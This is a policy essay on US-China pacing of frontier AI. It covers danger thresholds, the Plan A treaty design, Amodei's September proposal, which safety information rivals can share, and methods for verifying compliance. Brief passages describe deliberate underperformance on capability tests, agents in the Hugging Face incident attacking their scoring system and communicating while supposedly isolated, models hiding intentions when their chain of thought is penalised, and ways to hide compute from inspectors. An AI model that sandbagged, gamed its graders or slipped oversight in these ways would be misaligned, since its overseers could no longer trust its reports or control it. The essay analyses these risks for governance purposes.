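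Three months later the same group argued against using this approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses a version in which a company must convince auditors, through an argument called a safety case, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover writes that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so decisions would rest on disputed judgements made under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might continue as before, but with official approval. The approach could also slow development too late, which Westover compares to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

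Amodei takes the other side. According to Lifland, he prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, whereas Lifland prefers limiting research compute. Westover's objections seem stronger for now. If an auditor is wrong about how much compute a company used, a second auditor can check the records, but there is no comparable way to check a judgement that a new kind of model is safe. A government could also use contested risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if every company had the same compute limit.

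A risk ceiling would probably slow the leading country first, since more capable models can do more damage. It might slow China first, however, if Chinese companies had much weaker safeguards. If only the United States adopted a ceiling, the AI Futures Project would set it at the lowest risk the country could achieve while staying ahead. Washington would loosen the ceiling if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

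### IFP's danger threshold

IFP proposes leaving research alone until it crosses a danger threshold, at which point the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work. That work could include selling existing models more widely, making models safer, developing new applications, or strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

The scheme follows from five criteria that IFP sets for any policy in this area. The policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a government is likely to misuse. IFP hopes that thresholds could make a compromise easier, because much of the disagreement is about how fast automated research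 will go. Someone who thinks a dangerous speed-up is impossible can accept a rule that applies only if one happens.

The thresholds don't exist yet. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress and asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP doesn't settle which activities the rule should cover, and it acknowledges that if progress is exponential, policymakers may have little time to decide. A company might also stay below a threshold by training its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's records for signs of cheating.

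A capability threshold also tends to slow the leader first, which fits badly with IFP's wish not to disadvantage careful countries. Suppose the United States crosses a threshold 8 months before China and then works at half speed. By the time China gets there, the United States will have made only 4 months' worth of progress, so the gap in capability will have halved. If China then slows down equally, it will still reach each new level 8 months after the United States, but the capability gap will stay at half its original size. If China ignores the threshold, it will catch up. IFP wants the two governments to develop guidelines together, and it would extend the American lead beforehand so that the United States could slow down first without falling behind.

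### What changes when China joins

The main benefit of an international arrangement is time. American pacing alone might gain a year, but the AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could gain several years, perhaps decades. Governments could use that time to test and correct difficult rules, such as a risk ceiling. They would also control the fastest developers in both countries, so they could aim for a much lower risk without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

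In return, each country would have to show the other more of its AI work. Washington can choose auditors for American companies, protect whistleblowers and punish cheats, but Beijing would have little reason to trust those auditors. The two governments would need inspectors or technical checks that both accept, probably with deeper access than a domestic rule requires.

An agreement could also make publishing research more attractive. If the United States alone published its methods, it would give them to China and get nothing in return. Under an agreement, each country could read the other's work and more easily check whether the other was following the rules. The United States would still give up more, since it has more to reveal, unless Chinese companies were going to steal the methods anyway.

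Even a halt would be harder to arrange between countries. If nobody had prepared a way to check that chips were only serving customers, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other. Preparation would make this unnecessary, so the burden of preparing now has to be weighed against the disruption of a later emergency.

A long agreement also creates a new danger, because countries can keep accumulating chips that they aren't allowed to use for frontier research. The AI Futures Project compares this compute to dry tinder. The longer the agreement lasts, the faster the race could be if it collapses. Under a 5% limit, a country that left the agreement could quickly multiply its research compute by 20. If its total compute had also grown tenfold during the agreement, the increase would be 200-fold, and by the square-root rule its research would go about 14 times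 as fast.

The United States could also be worse off after a collapse than before the agreement. In the table's example, it starts with ten times China's compute and later has only twice as much. An equal-share rule would have given China time to build chips while American research moved slowly, though the rule would not have caused the change in the compute ratio.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed public design for such an agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). The group presents this story about the next 14 years as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will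 cut corners and race ahead.

In *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, each country begins by declaring where its AI chips are. The world then stops new training runs while existing models continue to serve customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their methods. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, other rules limit how much new compute countries may add, and permits for it are auctioned.

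Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the plan's four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments should prevent automated research from setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. Data centres that train frontier models should reveal their methods, while those that serve customers stay private. Several companies in several countries should be able to reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. Finally, progress should be reversible if the agreement fails.

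Plan A therefore deliberately gives up much of the American capability lead. If both countries publish their methods and are meant to reach similar capabilities, the United States can stay ahead mainly through its larger supply of chips, and only as far as the rules on new compute allow. This is a large concession for Washington, and it makes sense only if a long delay greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The concession also removes one of Beijing's main objections to pacing, that a slowdown would lock in America's advantage.

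"Mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to stop either country from using the years of an agreement to prepare for a sudden race. If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy the chips the other has added since the agreement began, for example with kill switches built into the other's data centres. Suppose the United States had grown from 100 units of compute to 1,000 under the agreement, and China from 10 to 500. Destroying the new chips would return them to 100 and 10, restoring the original US compute lead.

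But destroying chips doesn't erase what researchers have learned. After ten years of published research, a country could get far more out of its remaining 100 units than it could at the start, so a race after the agreement collapsed would still be faster than one today. Kill switches would also be tempting targets in a crisis. Each government would have to believe that the other would use them only if the agreement had really failed, and that no hacker could set them off.

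Hidden chips are another weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a regime in which 98.5% of chips are at audited sites, which leaves 1.5% of the world's compute outside. If the rules allowed only 5% for frontier research, a secret project with all the hidden chips would have 30% as much compute as all the legal research. In practice, the hidden chips would probably belong to many owners, and a secret project could not easily hire the best researchers. But a small amount of hidden compute matters more as the limit on legal research gets tighter.

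One objection to Plan A at every stage is that it has no procedure for making decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes its openness about how companies train AI but calls the plan only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see all the compute and hold each other to the agreement, but says much less about how they would make joint decisions. Over 14 years, somebody would have to decide when training could resume, whether a new method was too dangerous and whether a violation was serious enough to end the agreement. If the United States and China each had a veto, a dispute could stop all progress or prevent any response to a danger.

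### What Amodei, Altman and Musk proposed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was new, since SpaceX had been absent from the July statement.

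These endorsements committed nobody to a particular limit. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. The posts Brewster quotes contain no number, no date and no condition about China.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets evaluators check compliance with a limit but doesn't impose one.

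He argued that an extra year or two would now be worth much more than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. If that is right, a delay of a few weeks would hardly be enough.

In November Anthropic went further and agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research. It also delayed one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates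 the effect. With delays this small, the voluntary limits are so far useful mainly as practice.

Amodei meant his plan to preserve the American lead as well. He wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice it, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. In his November essay, he backs three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. If both countries limited research by the same percentage while tighter controls held back China's chip supply, the American advantage in research compute would grow. Beijing understood this and called the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s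 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

American critics objected to other parts of it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't adequately support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or how China would react if America gained an overwhelming one. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

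*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. His suspicion resembles Beijing's, since an equal percentage limit preserves the order among companies just as it does among countries, and the leading company therefore has the most to gain from one.

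## What safety information can rivals share without sharing capabilities?

Plan A would end secrecy by making both countries publish their research. Neither government is close to accepting that, so in a more likely arrangement each would choose what to tell the other. The United States has a selfish reason to share some safety information with China, since an unsafe Chinese model could harm Americans too. But much of what makes a model safe also makes it more useful, and a rival can use some safety knowledge to build a stronger model.

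### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts from four risks of cooperation. Joint safety research might advance the most capable models everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It might also expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, two countries studying how an AI system could attack a power grid would have to discuss the weaknesses of their own grids. Finally, it might let a hostile partner do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

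The paper applies these risks to four areas of research and finds two of them easier for rivals to work on together:

- **Verification (easier).** These methods confirm a claim that one country has already made, such as how much compute a training run used. Confirming the claim does little to improve anybody's models. But an inspector in a data centre might notice which security systems protect it, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.
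- **Protocols (easier).** These are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what everyone already knows, and nobody has to open a system to write them. The main danger is that a country shapes the standard to favour its own companies.
- **Infrastructure (harder).** Shared software and computing clusters have many uses, so a partner could turn them to capabilities research or tamper with them. Some testing software is harmless enough that the British and Singaporean governments have already made theirs public.
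- **Evaluations (harder).** Testing a model does not improve it directly. But good tests often include techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and tests for hacking or weapons skills draw on classified knowledge.

Bucknall and colleagues base their ranking on reasoning about what could leak, without measuring what has leaked. They deliberately leave out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, and they don't conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas. The omission matters most for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, so a country could agree to many of them and still not know how to control its next model.

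Other sources differ slightly on what is safe to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical cooperation and stick to risk-management protocols and incident reporting. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, is more hopeful about evaluations, since both governments already assess AI systems and would mainly need to make their methods compatible. The disagreement shrinks when tests are separated by purpose, because comparing tests of whether a chatbot can help build a weapon reveals a great deal of sensitive information, while comparing tests of whether it gives false answers reveals almost none.

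### Seven kinds of information

A research area is therefore too broad a category for deciding what to share. The table divides safety information into narrower categories, ordered roughly from least to most sensitive. They are based on the arguments above and the incidents of 2026, and no government or company has adopted them.

| Kind of information | What a rival learns about safety | What it learns about building stronger models | What the sender could withhold |
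|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident warnings** | That a failure can happen, and how to spot it | Little, unless the warning describes an unreleased model | The model's scores and training, and any software flaws still open to attack |
| **Safeguards against misuse** | How to detect and block dangerous requests | Little | The exact filters and the known ways around them |
| **Test results** | Which dangers have become real | How far ahead the sender is, and what is possible | Exact scores |
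| **Test methods** | How to find a danger before release | Ways to get more out of a model, and a target to train towards | Those techniques, and the test questions |
| **Alignment methods** | How to make a model do what its developers intend | Often a lot | Code, training data and settings |
| **Details of dangerous capabilities** | Exactly what to guard against | How to use a model for attacks or weapons | Almost everything except the type of danger |
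| **Model internals** | How a model reaches its answers | Nearly everything, since the weights are the model | All of it |

The Hugging Face break-in shows that developers can learn a lot from an incident warning that reveals little about capabilities. Any developer that runs thousands of agents at once would benefit from knowing that agents with impossible tasks may attack the scoring system, and that supposedly isolated agents may find a way to talk to each other. OpenAI could share both lessons without describing how it trained the model. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident and take questions from the Chinese side. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what American developers observe is a huge way to influence China. The two governments have since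 agreed to set up an incident channel, which could carry such warnings.

Safeguards against misuse seem almost as easy to share, but sharing them would have limited benefit. Users can easily strip the safeguards out of China's open-weight models, and a filter that checks every request works only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Sharing American knowledge of such filters would therefore mostly help Chinese companies protect their own chatbots, and would do little about the downloadable models that worry US officials.

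Rivals can test each other's released models, so sharing those scores gives nothing away. Scores for an unreleased model would reveal the true size of the lead, and the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals who know exactly how close they are may take less care. The two countries could instead agree on a level of dangerous capability and tell each other only when a model reaches it. China would learn, for example, that American developers had built a model that could break into a bank's computers without help, but not how far the model exceeded that level. Even this would reveal that such a model can be built, which is sometimes the most useful thing for a rival to know.

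The sensitive part of a test method can be very small. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such tricks because a test that underestimates what a model can do will also underestimate the danger. But the same tricks make the model better at other tasks, and some developers have since built this one into their reasoning models. Rivals could share what a test covers and the conditions for passing it, while keeping private their methods for getting the best performance from a model.

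The details of dangerous capabilities would be hard to share even if the lead were not at stake. Werbach points out that countries feel threatened when a rival has AI that finds unknown software flaws or manipulates people, but value having it themselves, and he expects neither country to give it up. A full account of what a model can do to a power grid would warn the other government, but it would also describe a weapon.

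Researchers need to look inside a model to find out whether it is hiding its aims. Rivals can't share the internals of their closed models, but researchers can study open-weight models without permission. American and Chinese scientists could both study the same published Chinese model and compare what they found. Such a model would be some months behind the frontier, so they might miss problems that appear only in the strongest systems.

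### Publishing alignment research even if China doesn't

Alignment methods are the hardest case because sharing them could do the most good but may also reveal the most about capabilities. The Center for American Progress proposed that both governments declare the latest research on alignment and control a public good and commit to publishing it. It argues that such research gives no country or company a lasting competitive advantage. Keeping the best method secret only makes it more likely that somebody else will build a model nobody can control.

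The Center would want the United States to publish some of this work even if China published nothing in return. Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control, which would benefit Americans whatever Beijing does. Chinese developers might also build the methods into their open-weight models, which American companies download. The Center limits the proposal to alignment and control, and thinks American laboratories have every right to guard the rest of their technology against Chinese companies.

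But alignment has been a commercial advantage before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT.

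A safety method can also help a rival without making its models more capable. If a Chinese company has a powerful model that it is afraid to use because the model behaves unpredictably, a better way to control the model would let the company use it, including for AI research.

Sharing safety research can also make racing more attractive by making it less deadly, as the two-player game shows. Suppose shared research halved every probability of catastrophe. If both countries were going to race anyway, each would lose 15 points instead of 30, so sharing would clearly be worthwhile. But the smallest prize that would tempt a country to cheat on a pacing agreement would also fall, from 15 to 7.5. Two countries that value winning at 12 could previously have trusted each other to pace, losing 5 points each. Now each would do better by racing, and both would lose 15. This is a reason to combine shared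 research with checks on cheating, but a poor reason to keep the research secret when both countries are already racing.

Some safety knowledge carries no such risk because using it lowers a model's performance. One example, from the AI Futures Project, is not training against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A developer that penalizes bad thoughts there may only teach the model to stop writing them down. A Chinese company that applied this lesson would gain a way to notice dangerous intentions in its models and would, if anything, develop them a little more slowly. It seems safe for the United States to publish such warnings without conditions. However, a company under pressure to keep up has less reason to follow them than to copy a method that improves its product.

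So the Center's case is strong for findings about what goes wrong and for precautions that slow a developer down. It is weaker for new training methods, which somebody has to judge individually.

### Who should approve a redaction?

The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on published safety research, with a procedure for deciding what they can withhold. Companies would publish all the results by default. They would also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. A researcher who wanted to withhold anything else would appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case with full access to the original records.

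But the auditors would have to make sure that any progress in *capabilities* was published, so that no company could profit from labeling ordinary product research as safety work. A government guarding its lead might find this surprising, because Chinese competitors would also read the results.

A government could reverse the instruction, so that auditors removed whatever would help a rival and published the rest. That would protect the lead, but a company could then label its capabilities research as safety work and keep the valuable results secret with the auditors' approval. The group offers a more complicated version that avoids both problems. The research stays inside the company, while auditors confirm that it is really about safety and estimate how much the company's models would gain from it. The government then adjusts the required share of compute to allow for that gain. This keeps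 the research from rivals, but it also means that other developers learn nothing about safety from it.

### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

A November 2026 case involving an American company and an American evaluator shows how the choice works in practice. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on each stage of training and the compute it used, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

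METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

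The same evidence matters for both safety and capabilities. To judge whether progress will keep accelerating, an evaluator needs to know which stages of training are improving the models and how much compute each stage takes. A competitor with those figures could skip many of the experiments that Anthropic ran to find them. The scores of unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though the internal models make that argument untenable.

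METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Besides technical secrets, secrecy can also hide how close a company's models are to a safety threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one important indicator stood at 1.97. In its *Review of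 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version could hardly have known how close the models were to that threshold.

Anthropic has been more open about whether its models misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. In March, METR (2026) had also read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and had commented on what Anthropic removed from the public version. These cases fit the table's ordering, in which evidence of a failure is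 easier to share than evidence of how a company makes progress. They don't prove it, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had much less to reveal than the November team.

If Anthropic won't show this evidence to other American developers, it certainly won't show it to Chinese ones. Beijing could receive the conclusion, but unless it could check it independently, it would have to trust an American nonprofit that had accepted an American company's redactions. The conclusion is also useful to a competitor, because a Chinese laboratory that reads that automation has doubled a rival's speed knows that investing in automation is worthwhile.

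Governments might get more of the evidence than the public does. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. An evaluator could see all the evidence, the company's own government most of it, and a foreign government only the conclusions. Sharing less evidence protects the lead better but requires the recipient to take more on trust.

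### How the United States told Moscow about nuclear locks

The United States has given safety technology to an enemy before. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, sometimes with only one American sentry guarding them. The weapons laboratories responded with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe.

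His administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks as well. A rogue Soviet officer or a stolen Soviet bomb could start a war that neither government wanted, and it would harm Americans as much as a deliberate attack. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions publicly at an arms-control symposium in Michigan, where word of them could reach Moscow. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced that decision.

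In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that even when the leading country can see the benefit of such sharing, whether it succeeds depends heavily on how complex the technology is. An early PAL was little more than a combination lock, so the Americans could explain the principle and let Soviet engineers work out the rest. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, also stress that the first designs were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident.

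Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so nobody could fully explain the lock without explaining part of the bomb. When China asked for help with PALs in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away weapon designs. Ding argues that written instructions are also not enough to share complex technology. Experts have to work side by side, and governments allow that only after the experts have built trust over years. American and Russian weapons scientists began working side by side in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories worked together to secure Russian warheads and nuclear material.

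The receiving country also has to trust what it is given. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but the money went to things like helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, not PALs. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret off switch. Chinese developers could suspect the same of safety software from an American laboratory.

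The comparison with AI holds best for simple things, such as a warning, a definition or a general principle. It fails for alignment methods because training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet Union also already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so sharing an American lock did not weaken the American position, but a Chinese laboratory 8 months behind might use what it learned to catch up.

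Kennedy's officials also had a lock that worked. Nobody yet has a method that reliably keeps a very capable AI system under control, so American developers would be sharing research in progress, much of which depends on the code and habits of the team that produced it. This makes the research more like the complex technology of the 1990s than the combination lock of 1962. The US government owned both the bombs and the locks, whereas the AI research belongs to companies that compete with each other as well as with China.

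RAND concludes from the PAL case that experts need to start talking well before their governments want anything from them. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed their official cooperation in the field, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The experts who met at the centre in July 2026 came from outside government channels.

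AI researchers start from a better position in one respect. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017, American scientists have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. But companies own much of the knowledge now in dispute, and a company that redacts an American evaluator's report is unlikely to let its engineers work with Chinese engineers.

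## How could each side check the other without exposing its secrets?

An inspector should be able to find out whether the other country is keeping to a pacing arrangement and learn nothing else. This is difficult because the best evidence also reveals secrets. A laboratory's training records could confirm that it uses only 5% of its compute to make models more capable, but they also contain the methods behind its lead. Anthropic would not let METR publish details of that kind even in an American report. Satellite photographs don't expose those methods, but they show almost nothing about what the chips are doing.

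*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by twelve researchers from China, the United States and Britain (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how governments can turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that somebody can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo lists some claims that are narrow enough: that certain chips run only inference, that a company's researchers are using a particular model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

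Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and inspections fit under oversight, cryptography under proof, and meters and secure chips under infrastructure. They also consider how to develop the tools so that both countries trust them. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding an arrangement both governments could accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. The paper is therefore a joint research agenda, which no government has endorsed.

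### What nuclear inspectors could see

Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation, and nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rivals checking each other. Its negotiators often found ways to let inspectors verify one fact without seeing the rest. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. They were not allowed to watch the production lines, but they could examine anything leaving the factory that was large enough to contain a banned missile. Under later treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape.

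Both countries also have to trust the instruments. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open Skies Treaty handled this for surveillance flights. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at agreed resolutions, or it could supply its own aircraft.

What rivals can check has also determined what they can agree on. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would allow a year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. They never closed the gap, and that summer they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect an explosion from afar. Underground tests continued. The two countries did not ratify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of those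 tests until 1990, two years after the Joint Verification Experiment.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control methods carry over to AI (NIPP, 2026). It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. This is a fair objection to an agreement that only counts chips, since the same chip can be used to answer a customer's question or to train the next model. But governments can count chips, and most AI verification methods try to find out how a developer uses them.

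| Method | What the checker sees | What stays hidden | Readiness and known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites, heat images and chip records** | Large buildings, their cooling equipment, and who bought the chips | All the computing inside | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| **Power meters** | How much electricity the chips draw from moment to moment | Code, data and weights | Simple equipment, but unproven against deliberate disguise |
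| **Chips that report what they run** | A signed statement identifying the software or model | The contents of the software or model | Limited versions exist; strong ones need new designs |
| **Re-running a random sample** | Whether a piece of work gives the declared result | The work itself, if a trusted cluster releases only the verdict | Early pilots; one rack of modern chips can cost over $3 million |
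| **Cryptographic proofs** | That a particular computation took place | Everything else about it | Too slow for frontier models |
| **AI inspectors** | A short answer from an AI that has read the records | The records | An early idea; may be easy to fool |
| **Resident auditors** | Records, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | Whatever the company may redact from their reports | In use at two US companies |

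### Finding the data centres

Every other method depends on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think verification is likely to fail first at hidden sites.

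A search for data centres usually begins with building permits, company documents and sales records, and analysts then confirm each site with satellite images. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

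In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records could help, but only if the other country's power companies cooperate. The records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip data centre.

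Chip records could also help each side check the other. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because one company makes nearly all the most advanced ones, only three make the fast memory they need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Both countries would also need help from other governments because, according to IFP, American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute in third countries.

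Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a country could hide a site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. A site in that range could be enough to undermine a strict limit. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million chips to China, so an agreement that let China use 5% of them for frontier research would allow it 56,000. A hidden site with 100,000 similar chips would bring the total to 156,000, nearly three times the limit.

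Hidden training projects will become harder to detect as training methods improve. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after, which is well below what satellites can reliably find. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would monitor any group of chips with at least the computing power of 16 H100s, and a group that small could not be found from the air. An agreement lasting many years would therefore have to rely increasingly on chip registries, informants and spies. An agreement covering only the next year or two could still rely mainly on watching the largest sites, because a hidden project of modest size could not yet keep up with the leading laboratories.

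### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, the least intrusive way to learn what it does is to measure its electricity use. During a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use is high and peaks at the same time. Inference tends to use less power, and to use it more evenly, because the chips are answering many separate requests. IFP suggests attaching simple meters, like those in homes. An inspector could use the readings to infer the type of work without seeing any code, data or weights.

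Early evidence suggests that metering may easily distinguish training from inference when operators aren't trying to hide anything. Nobody knows how well it would work against an operator who disguised training as inference or tampered with the meter. Disguising training would probably waste computing power, so metering could make cheating more expensive even if it didn't always catch it.

Power meters also work better for some pacing limits than for others. They could help enforce a halt on large training runs. But reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks and scoring its attempts, so on a meter it may look much more like inference than older kinds of training do. An AI system doing research inside a laboratory is also running inference. Power readings cannot show whether a model is writing a customer's software or designing its own successor, so a limit on automated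 AI research would need other evidence.

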